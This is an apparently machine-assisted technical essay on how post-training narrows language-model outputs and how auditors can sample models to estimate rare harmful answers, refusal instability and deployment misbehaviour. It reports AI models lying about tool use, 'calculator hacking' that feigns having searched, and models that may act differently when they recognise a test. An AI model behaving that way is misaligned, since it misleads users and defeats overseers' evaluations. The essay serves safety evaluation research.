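The optimum gives every answer a positive probability if all rewards are finite, the penalty is positive and the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. Language models meet the last condition because their final step, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. A reward of minus infinity for forbidden answers would reduce their probability to zero. The trained model has the optimum's exact probabilities only if training reaches the optimum.

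Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward. Its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or splits it in any way among answers tied for first, and gives every other answer exactly zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A softmax with finite inputs can approach zero but never reach it, so even this training makes an answer impossible only in the limit.

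Training may also approach that limit slowly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i and aᵢ for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the learner's current average. During training without a penalty, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

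d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so training suppresses a bad outcome more weakly as it becomes rare. With one good outcome worth 1 and one bad outcome worth 0, the equation implies that the bad outcome's probability eventually falls in proportion to one over the training time. Reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million would take about a thousand times as much training. Real networks use the same weights for many answers, so training on common answers also changes the probabilities of rare ones, and the actual decline could be faster or slower. If developers stop training early, a harmful answer may still be more likely than the formula for the optimum predicts.

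The penalty's effect also depends on how the software computes it. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require every possible answer, so developers estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that some common estimators do not optimise the intended objective. One has an average gradient of zero, so on average it has the same effect as no penalty. In tests on mathematics problems, it made training unstable at several settings.

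Shah and colleagues also found a biased gradient in the penalty used by GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), by accident. With a forward penalty, the optimum is βπ₀/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This formula also gives a positive probability to every answer the reference model can produce, but the harmful answer in the example above would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.46 per cent, or 1 in 220, instead of 2 in a million. GRPO may not reach that optimum either, so a stated value of β is not enough to work out how rare a harmful answer has become.

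### What "designed to mode collapse" means

Some researchers use the KL penalty to prevent collapse. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines it with an entropy bonus partly for that reason. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper seems to contradict both these researchers and the result that every answer keeps some probability.

The apparent contradiction comes from the meaning of "mode collapse". GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. A distribution can therefore collapse by their definition without giving any answer a probability of zero. At β = 0.01, for example, the second acceptable answer in the table still has a probability of about 1 in 700 million. The abstract of the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*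 describes probability that "concentrates on a single high-reward region", which is compatible with small probabilities elsewhere.

"Designed" refers to the objective's optimum. If the penalty is weak and the scores are unequal, even perfect training would concentrate probability on one kind of answer, so more computing power or a better algorithm would not help. A strong enough penalty can preserve several good answers, but it also leaves more probability on bad ones.

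The penalty can also determine which answer dominates. In one of the paper's examples, a first group of answers has a reward of 0.75 and a second has a reward of 1.0, but the reference model makes an answer from the first group about 6.7 times as likely as one from the second. The optimum favours the first group when β is above about 0.13 and the second when β is below that.

When two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is common in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. The lack of variety then comes from the reference model, and the reward does not correct it.

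### Why training can settle on one of several equally good answers

In practice, training can narrow the answers further than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. The optimum would have kept the starting ratio between the numbers, but across several penalty strengths and random seeds, the model came to produce only one number in all but one run. That number was usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Some runs ended on 2, even though the optimum favours 1 in every run.

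Sinha and colleagues' equation suggests that training favours the correct answer that is already more common. Suppose a model gives one correct answer half the time, an equally good one 30 per cent of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying that advantage by each answer's probability gives 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the gap between them grows. In an experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus.

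Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but the equation also implies that it slows down. A correct answer has an advantage because wrong answers lower the average reward, so its advantage shrinks as mistakes disappear. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the idealised learner would stop changing. Real training uses small batches of samples, and chance differences between batches could also push a model towards one answer. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference ratio, though in the experiment with 1 and 2 it was usually too weak to preserve both.

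Narrowing on one prompt can also spread to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO on mathematics problems and counted the different final answers they gave. During training, the models gave fewer different answers than the starting model did in the same number of samples, even to problems they had not yet solved. All the attempts on those problems had earned zero, so the rewards could not have favoured one answer over another. Song and colleagues conclude that narrowing on solved problems had spread to the unsolved ones. The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so it does not describe this effect. By the same mechanism, training could in principle raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt that no developer included.

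### DPO's pressure on rejected answers

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward through probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivation in *FestDPO* (2026) shows that Z(x) cancels in this difference, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

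The condition of finite rewards can fail in DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one answer beats another with certainty only if the difference in reward is infinite. Many datasets contain a single judgement per pair, so the preferred answer appears to win every time. DPO can then keep reducing its loss by making the rejected answer ever less likely relative to the preferred one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an objection from the developers of IPO, a rival method, that DPO overfits the pairs and neglects the KL penalty when preferences are nearly unanimous. The rejected answer's probability would reach zero only after endless training, but β no longer sets a floor for it.

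DPO depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so both can become less likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which the reference model gives one answer half the time and divides the rest equally among several others. With ten others and β at 0.1, the example's formula reduces the first answer's probability from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to one answer that was not in the training pairs, because the model wrongly extrapolates a high reward for it. The example is artificial, but it means that rejecting known harmful answers does not guarantee that the probability moves to safe ones, since some of it could go to answers that no rater has seen.

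### Raters' preference for familiar text

Raters' preferences can also narrow outputs during reward training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and links it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

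They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α ln π₀(y | x), where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect among equally useful answers as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2, so a 60:40 split between two such answers becomes 69:31 and a 95:5 split becomes about 99.7:0.3. Typicality bias therefore works as a tie-breaker, and it reduces rare answers by the largest proportion.

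To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates should not go directly into the formula for γ, because the test in *Verbalized Sampling* used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

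The test also matched answers on correctness alone, so raters may have partly preferred clearer writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, which would give raters a good reason to prefer more predictable answers. It also found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Typicality bias is a plausible cause of narrowing in preference training, but it cannot directly explain diversity lost during SFT, which uses no comparisons, or during reinforcement learning in which a program scores the answers.

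### Imitation of few teachers

SFT affects diversity earlier, by shaping the reference model that later stages start from. Its loss is −ln π(y | x), averaged over the example answers. The loss would be infinite if any example had zero probability, so training keeps some probability on every answer in the data. Nothing in the loss keeps probability on other answers. Their total probability falls as the examples' probability rises, and ordinary SFT has no KL penalty to limit the drop.

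Imitation does not always narrow a model's outputs, though. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is higher when answers are less varied. Before further training, three of four small assistants gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After SFT on enough human responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and SFT moved both towards the human level.

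Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the model's matching rate differs from the data's by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence of the model from the distribution behind the data. A model that imitates its data closely must therefore have about the same variety as the data. The experiments used human answers, but the bound also applies to text from other models, so a model that closely imitates narrow teacher answers will be narrow too. This supports, but does not prove, Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that data from only two teacher models caused much of the early loss of variety in Olmo's Think line.

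Small datasets can narrow a model even when the teachers are varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found less varied output after SFT across several model families. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Their main training set paired instructions with example answers, whereas Skobelev and colleagues had many people's answers to the same questions, which may explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions.

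More examples per prompt may not be enough either. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on varied sampling that is unrelated to the PRISM prompt set, notes that training on one solution per problem misses many valid approaches, and that extra solutions do not help if training still collapses them into one dominant approach.

### Lower probability and deleted capability

All these methods change how likely an answer is, but none has a step that finds and deletes a capability. The probability of eliciting an answer depends on the prompt. If training reduces the probability of advice to burn a wasp nest with petrol to two in a million for a plain question about wasps, the same advice may still be much more likely in a story, in another language or late in a long conversation.

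However, a softmax gives some probability even to random letters and to a correct proof that the model could produce only by extraordinary luck, so a positive probability is not evidence of a capability. A more useful test is whether a realistic prompt, or a little further training, can make the output likely. If post-training had deleted the capability, the output would stay about as unlikely as a lucky guess under all such attempts. Ordinary post-training might delete a capability in some cases, but its objectives do not require it, and a low probability on one prompt does not show that it has happened.

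## Does a single sample show an auditor what the model usually does?

After diversity collapse, one sampled answer usually shows how the model typically answers that prompt, but it reveals little about the model's rare answers or about other prompts. An auditor who wants an average failure rate should therefore use most of the samples on new prompts. Some prompts still need repeated samples, because the auditor can't otherwise tell whether the model's answers to the same prompt agree.

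### Common and rare answers in a small sample

In the wasp example, post-training raised the share of pest controller answers from 40 to 97 per cent and cut the share of petrol answers from 10 to 0.1 per cent. The table shows how this changes what an auditor can expect to see.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is the most common kind of answer | 40% | 97% |
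| Two samples are of the same kind | 30% | 94% |
| Ten samples include the petrol answer | 65% | 1% |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the petrol answer | 29 | about 3,000 |

The chance that two samples agree is Σ pᵢ², the sum of the squared shares. Before post-training, this is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. After post-training, the first term alone is 0.94. The chance that k samples all miss an answer with probability p is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that ten samples include the petrol answer is therefore 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 before post-training and 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.01 after.

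The probabilities of all the answers add up to one, so the pest controller answer can become more likely only if other answers become less likely. Both changes come from this shift, which makes agreement more likely and the petrol answer harder to find.

Post-training can also make samples agree more often without making the petrol answer rarer. If it had moved only the spraying and winter answers to the pest controller answer, the pest controller answer would have 90 per cent of the probability and the petrol answer 10 per cent. Two samples would agree 82 per cent of the time, and ten samples would still include the petrol answer 65 per cent of the time. Agreement limits how common the other answers can be, but it does not show what they are. If two samples agree 94 per cent of the time and one answer dominates, that answer has about 97 per cent of the probability, but the remaining 3 per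 cent could be entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

Common failures become easier to find. If the model gives a harmful answer 97 per cent of the time, one sample will almost certainly reveal it.

The measured evidence that single samples become more representative after post-training is mostly indirect. In the Olmo 3 study, majority voting on school mathematics problems helped the Think model far less than the base model, so one answer from the Think model was nearly as useful as a vote. But the Think model had little room to improve, and applying this result to harmful requests is an inference.

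### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model fails across some population of prompts. The auditor draws m prompts at random and samples k answers to each. The estimate can be wrong because the prompts were unusually easy or hard for the model, or because the sampled answers were unusually good or bad. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance:

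Variance of the estimated failure rate = V_between / m + V_within / (mk)

The model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ. V_between is the variance of pᵢ across prompts. V_within is the average across prompts of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on prompt i. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. Running each prompt more times reduces only the noise that V_within adds to the measured failure rate, while using more prompts reduces the noise from both.

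The table applies the formula to a total of 1,000 answers from a model that fails 10 per cent of the time overall. The last two columns give the standard error, the square root of the variance, in percentage points.

| Where the model fails | V_between | V_within | 1,000 prompts, one answer each | 100 prompts, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, on 10% of prompts | 0.09 | 0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
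| Half the time, on 20% of prompts | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 10% of the time, on every prompt | 0 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first row, all ten answers to a prompt have the same result, so nine of them add no information. For a total of 1,000 answers, the variance is 0.09/1,000 with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and ten times as large, 0.09/100, with ten answers to each of 100 prompts.

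With one answer per prompt, the standard error is the same in every row because V_between and V_within always add up to f(1 − f), where f is the overall failure rate. Diversity collapse therefore does not make such an audit more precise unless it also changes the failure rate. Each answer better shows how the model usually responds to that prompt, but the results differ more from one prompt to the next.

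Miller describes the same trade-off for evaluators who lower the temperature to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being correct is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6, so unlimited repeats could remove two-thirds of the variance. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so V_within falls to zero, V_between rises to 1/4, and repeats no longer reduce the variance.

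Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1, the average score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 at temperature 0. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting. Post-training has a similar effect on the variance when it makes the most common answer more likely, but it can also change which answer is most common.

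For a fixed number of answers, the formula implies that using new prompts is always at least as good as repeating old ones. Repeats can be worthwhile when prompts are expensive, such as when an expert has to write each one. If a prompt costs c times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per prompt is √(c × V_within / V_between), with a minimum of one. When c is 20, an auditor should take five answers per prompt in the second row of the table but only one in the first.

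The new prompts also have to be independent. Ten paraphrases of one request may give little more information than ten repeats. Miller measures this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points.

### Testing whether answers agree

An auditor who takes one answer per prompt cannot tell whether a second answer would have been different. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, using a fixed test of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs on each. If all five runs would agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact score. But the results of that one run could look the same even if the other runs would disagree, so a valid margin of error has to cover both possibilities.

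One proposal is to spend part of the budget on repeat runs of randomly chosen tasks. With 1,100 runs, the evaluator runs every task once and 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements between the paired runs to set the margin of error. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower margins than choosing runs uniformly at random for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction was 30.6 per cent.

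If none of the 220 pairs disagreed, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that the average chance of disagreement was below about 1.4 per cent. That would rule out widespread inconsistency, but not rare failures. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a harmful answer on every prompt, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that all 220 pairs agreed. The margin of error also applies only to the chosen tasks, so an auditor generalising to other prompts has to allow for V_between.

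An auditor can also decide which prompts to repeat as the results come in. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests a procedure that directs more samples to prompts where the outcome is still uncertain. After collecting twice as many answers as there were prompts, the procedure had sampled only 51 per cent of the prompts on JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, but every prompt on three other benchmarks. A safety auditor could avoid this gap by first taking one answer to every prompt.

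Repeated samples can be misleading if they are drawn at an unrepresentative temperature. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that all the tested models looked safe with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, but that failures appeared when the researchers generated many more answers to the same prompts.

A failure rate also depends on how many attempts it covers. After post-training, the petrol answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in one attempt, but a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and avoid comparing single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as if they measured the same thing.

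### Refusals that change between samples

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how well a single answer represents a model's response to a harmful request. The study used four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

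The label changed at least once in 20 answers on 18 to 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. A single unusual answer counts as a change, so this figure would rise with more samples. Larsen also counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label, and 7 to 12 per cent of prompts met that definition.

Larsen calculated how often a smaller sample from Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the majority of five answers at the same temperature.

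| Temperature | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

At temperature 1, a single answer was therefore misleading on about one prompt in ten. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the answer being tested also counts as one of the five that decide the majority. The percentages also overstate how much a single answer reveals, because Llama refused in 83 per cent of its answers. An auditor who assumed that it always refused would often be right without testing anything.

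Requests involving copyrighted text were the most unstable, at 89.3 per cent of 112 prompts, compared with 22 per cent of 118 hacking prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts. About 100 unstable copyright prompts would account for most of the instability in the study, although the categories are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword. Larsen suggests that the models are less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. A single refusal is probably better evidence of what a model usually does when the request is plainly dangerous, although some hacking prompts were unstable too.

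Some of the changes in label came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text five times on 154 prompts, yet on nine of them the judge gave different labels to identical answers. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.1 per cent of the answers both had labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers on which they agreed, the share of prompts with a changed label fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. Judge error may not account for the whole fall, because the filter may also have removed answers that really were borderline.

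The share of prompts with a changed label also depends on the choice of labels. Averaged across the four models, it was 24.9 per cent with three labels, 17.8 per cent when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and 11.4 per cent when Larsen counted it as refusal.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts a user would need to get a harmful answer. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, and for these combinations the median expected number of attempts was two. They include requests that the models usually granted, so the median does not show that asking twice typically defeats a reliable refusal. An auditor who samples 20 answers has a 98 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

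The study did not include base models, so it cannot show whether post-training made single answers more representative. Larger models may also behave differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly all "Yes" or nearly all "No" answers to rephrased versions of a question, while the weaker Llama 3.1 split its answers more evenly. Those prompts were harmless, so the results are only weak evidence about refusals.

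### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used one answer per prompt on a much larger scale. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the model awaiting release write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

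This approach suits the variance formula because it uses many prompts drawn from real use. With 700,000 replies, a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would appear about 70 times, so the standard error would be about 12 per cent of the rate. A second reply to each conversation would help only to the extent that it differed from the first.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation's forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, a set of conversations that OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly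 in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecasts did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the real rate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better on average. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast had the rate falling from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for the previous model to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The score of 12 out of 13 covers only disallowed content, so this error does not contradict it.

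Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They separated this effect from changes in what users asked by using GPT-5.4 to generate new replies from its own production conversations. They calculated that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the error in any category would have been at most about 2.5-fold. More samples from the same faulty environment would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

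The researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit to detect it reliably. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the threshold was about one in 35,000, which means the behaviour would appear about 20 times on average. They assumed that the audit detects any new behaviour that appears at least ten times, but the evidence for this is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit would have detected calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was relatively common.

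This method usually misses much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1 million simulated ones, so auditors need other methods to estimate its probability.

With only one reply per conversation, an auditor also can't tell what causes a low failure rate. If seven replies in 700,000 are harmful, the model might always fail in one conversation out of 100,000, or it might have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in every conversation. The auditor could find out with little extra computation by generating more replies to the seven conversations. Nearly all the new replies would be harmful in the first case, and almost none in the second. Low output diversity makes the first case more likely, so generating a few more replies to each conversation that failed may be more useful than spreading the repeats evenly over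 the whole audit.

Using real conversations also reduces the risk that the model recognises a test. A GPT-5.2 detector classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its answers to a test prompt could all be consistent and still misrepresent how it behaves in use.

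Outside auditors usually lack access to recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts were still right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, so older public prompts can be useful for rough comparisons.

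### Variation in current frontier models

A model can answer paraphrased questions consistently and still be sensitive to details of the format. According to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions about values 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for people. But reversing the order of the options on a question about interest in politics changed one answer's share by about 10.6 percentage points for a Mistral model and 4.4 points for people. Other models hardly changed.

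In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They combined repeated answers with varied prompts, using 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the prompts include images and 228 are text only.

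The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this score, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. Even the best current models therefore vary enough for one correct answer to overstate their reliability.

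The size of the drop also shows how the errors are distributed. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers to be correct. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have answered all 16 correctly only about 70 per cent of the time. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in a small number of families. Yet the top five models could solve every family when allowed several tries, so they did not fail every time on any family. An auditor would need to ask many different questions to find the weak spots, then repeat those questions to measure how often the model fails on them.

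These results probably overstate how much the models vary on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the scores are a poor guide to text-only requests. The exam measures correctness on harmless questions, so it cannot show how consistently these models refuse harmful requests. It also does not compare models before and after post-training, so it cannot show whether diversity collapse made them more consistent.

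## Are rare harmful outputs removed or only made rare?

Ordinary post-training usually makes harmful outputs rare without removing them. Models that refuse nearly every harmful request on the first attempt often comply at least once in 10,000 attempts, and rewording the request can make compliance much more likely. The best evidence that harmful outputs can be removed comes from filtering the pretraining data so that a model never learns dangerous facts. Filtering seems to work for specialist knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests.

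### Three explanations for a clean test

Suppose an auditor makes a harmful request a hundred times and the model refuses every time. The model may be unable to give the harmful answer, may give it too rarely to appear in a hundred samples, or may give it readily in a context the auditor hasn't tried.

| State of the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It can no longer produce the behaviour | Varied prompts and changes to the model's internal activity all fail to produce it, and teaching it takes about as much training as for a similar model that never learned it |
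| It produces the behaviour rarely on this prompt | A few of many answers to the same prompt show it, and a person or a second judge confirms them |
| It produces the behaviour readily in another context | The behaviour becomes common when the wording, the format or the developer's instructions change |

Inability is the hardest to establish because many different attempts to elicit the behaviour must fail. Every answer keeps some probability, so "unable" can only mean that no realistic method makes the behaviour likely.

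### 10,000 answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five post-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The requests contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). The researchers took one greedy answer to each request, generated by always picking the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

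The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Olmo-3-7B, the safest model on both measures, went from one failed request to about 56.

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on greedy answers. In a smaller check with 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama failed on 11 per cent of requests and Qwen on 17 per cent. After about 1,000 answers per request, Llama had failed on more requests than Qwen, and still had at 10,000. This suggests that Qwen gave harmful answers more often than Llama, but to fewer requests.

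A popular service answers far more than 10,000 requests, though few users would ask the same thing that many times. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

Even 10,000 harmless answers would not show that the behaviour was gone, because a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 3,300 has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples.

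The comparison in the table changes both the number of answers and how the software chooses tokens, so some of the increase may come from switching to temperature 1. A service that samples at a lower temperature would probably produce fewer of these answers.

### Could the judge's mistakes explain the result?

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless samples 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests, almost exactly Qwen's result.

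Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make mistakes, but they don't report an error rate for theirs, a fine-tuned version of the small model Gemma-2B. An error rate below one in 10,000 is hard to achieve, and the judge in Larsen's study sometimes labelled identical answers differently.

The results limit how common false alarms could have been. If they were equally likely on every answer, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have flagged more than the 17.9 per cent of requests that Olmo failed. At that maximum rate, false alarms could explain all of Olmo's failures, but about 68 per cent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 56 per cent to Qwen would still have produced real failures.

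However, false alarms are probably more likely on some answers than on others. A judge may be more likely to wrongly flag a refusal that goes on to discuss the subject at length than a one-line refusal. If Llama writes more of these longer refusals than Olmo does, the limit calculated from Olmo's answers would be too low for Llama.

False alarms affect the smaller check less. At an error rate of one in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of requests would have a false alarm in 100 answers, but Llama failed on 11 per cent and Qwen on 17 per cent. The same error rate could explain many of the requests that produced just one flagged answer in 10,000. Five or more flagged answers to the same request would be much harder to explain, because only about 0.4 per cent of requests would have that many false alarms.

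People could settle much of the question by reading the flagged answers, which would be few for the rarest failures. They could also check whether the answers were useful. One Llama answer that scored 0.75 listed steps for making a false passport after a disclaimer that the information was general and educational, but a high score does not show that the steps would work. The judge may have missed some harmful answers, which would make the published figures too low.

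### No comparison with base models

Angell and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that harmful answers remain in the tail after post-training. Because they tested only post-trained models, the experiment cannot show how common those answers were before or whether diversity collapse made them rarer. Base models have no training in refusing requests, so post-training probably reduced the rate of harmful answers, but this is an inference.

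A measured drop in harmful outputs would not show that diversity collapse caused it. Refusal training could directly suppress harmful answers while leaving a model's stories and opinions as varied as before. A model could also lose most of its variety on stories without becoming any less likely to comply with a harmful request.

Olmo-3-7B appears in both this experiment and the diversity measurements. Its finished Instruct version had lost about two-thirds of the base model's diversity of meaning and had the fewest failures in Angell and colleagues' test. One model cannot establish a relationship, but researchers could send the same harmful requests to each of the published Olmo checkpoints and measure both the diversity of the answers and the rate of harmful ones. They would need to give the base model an assistant-style prompt, or it might continue the request instead of answering it.

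### The effect of ordinary rephrasing

Angell and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording of a request mattered. They asked another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase each request 25 times. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of them, which left 309 requests. The paraphrases imitated the different ways users might ask for the same thing and were not designed to defeat refusals.

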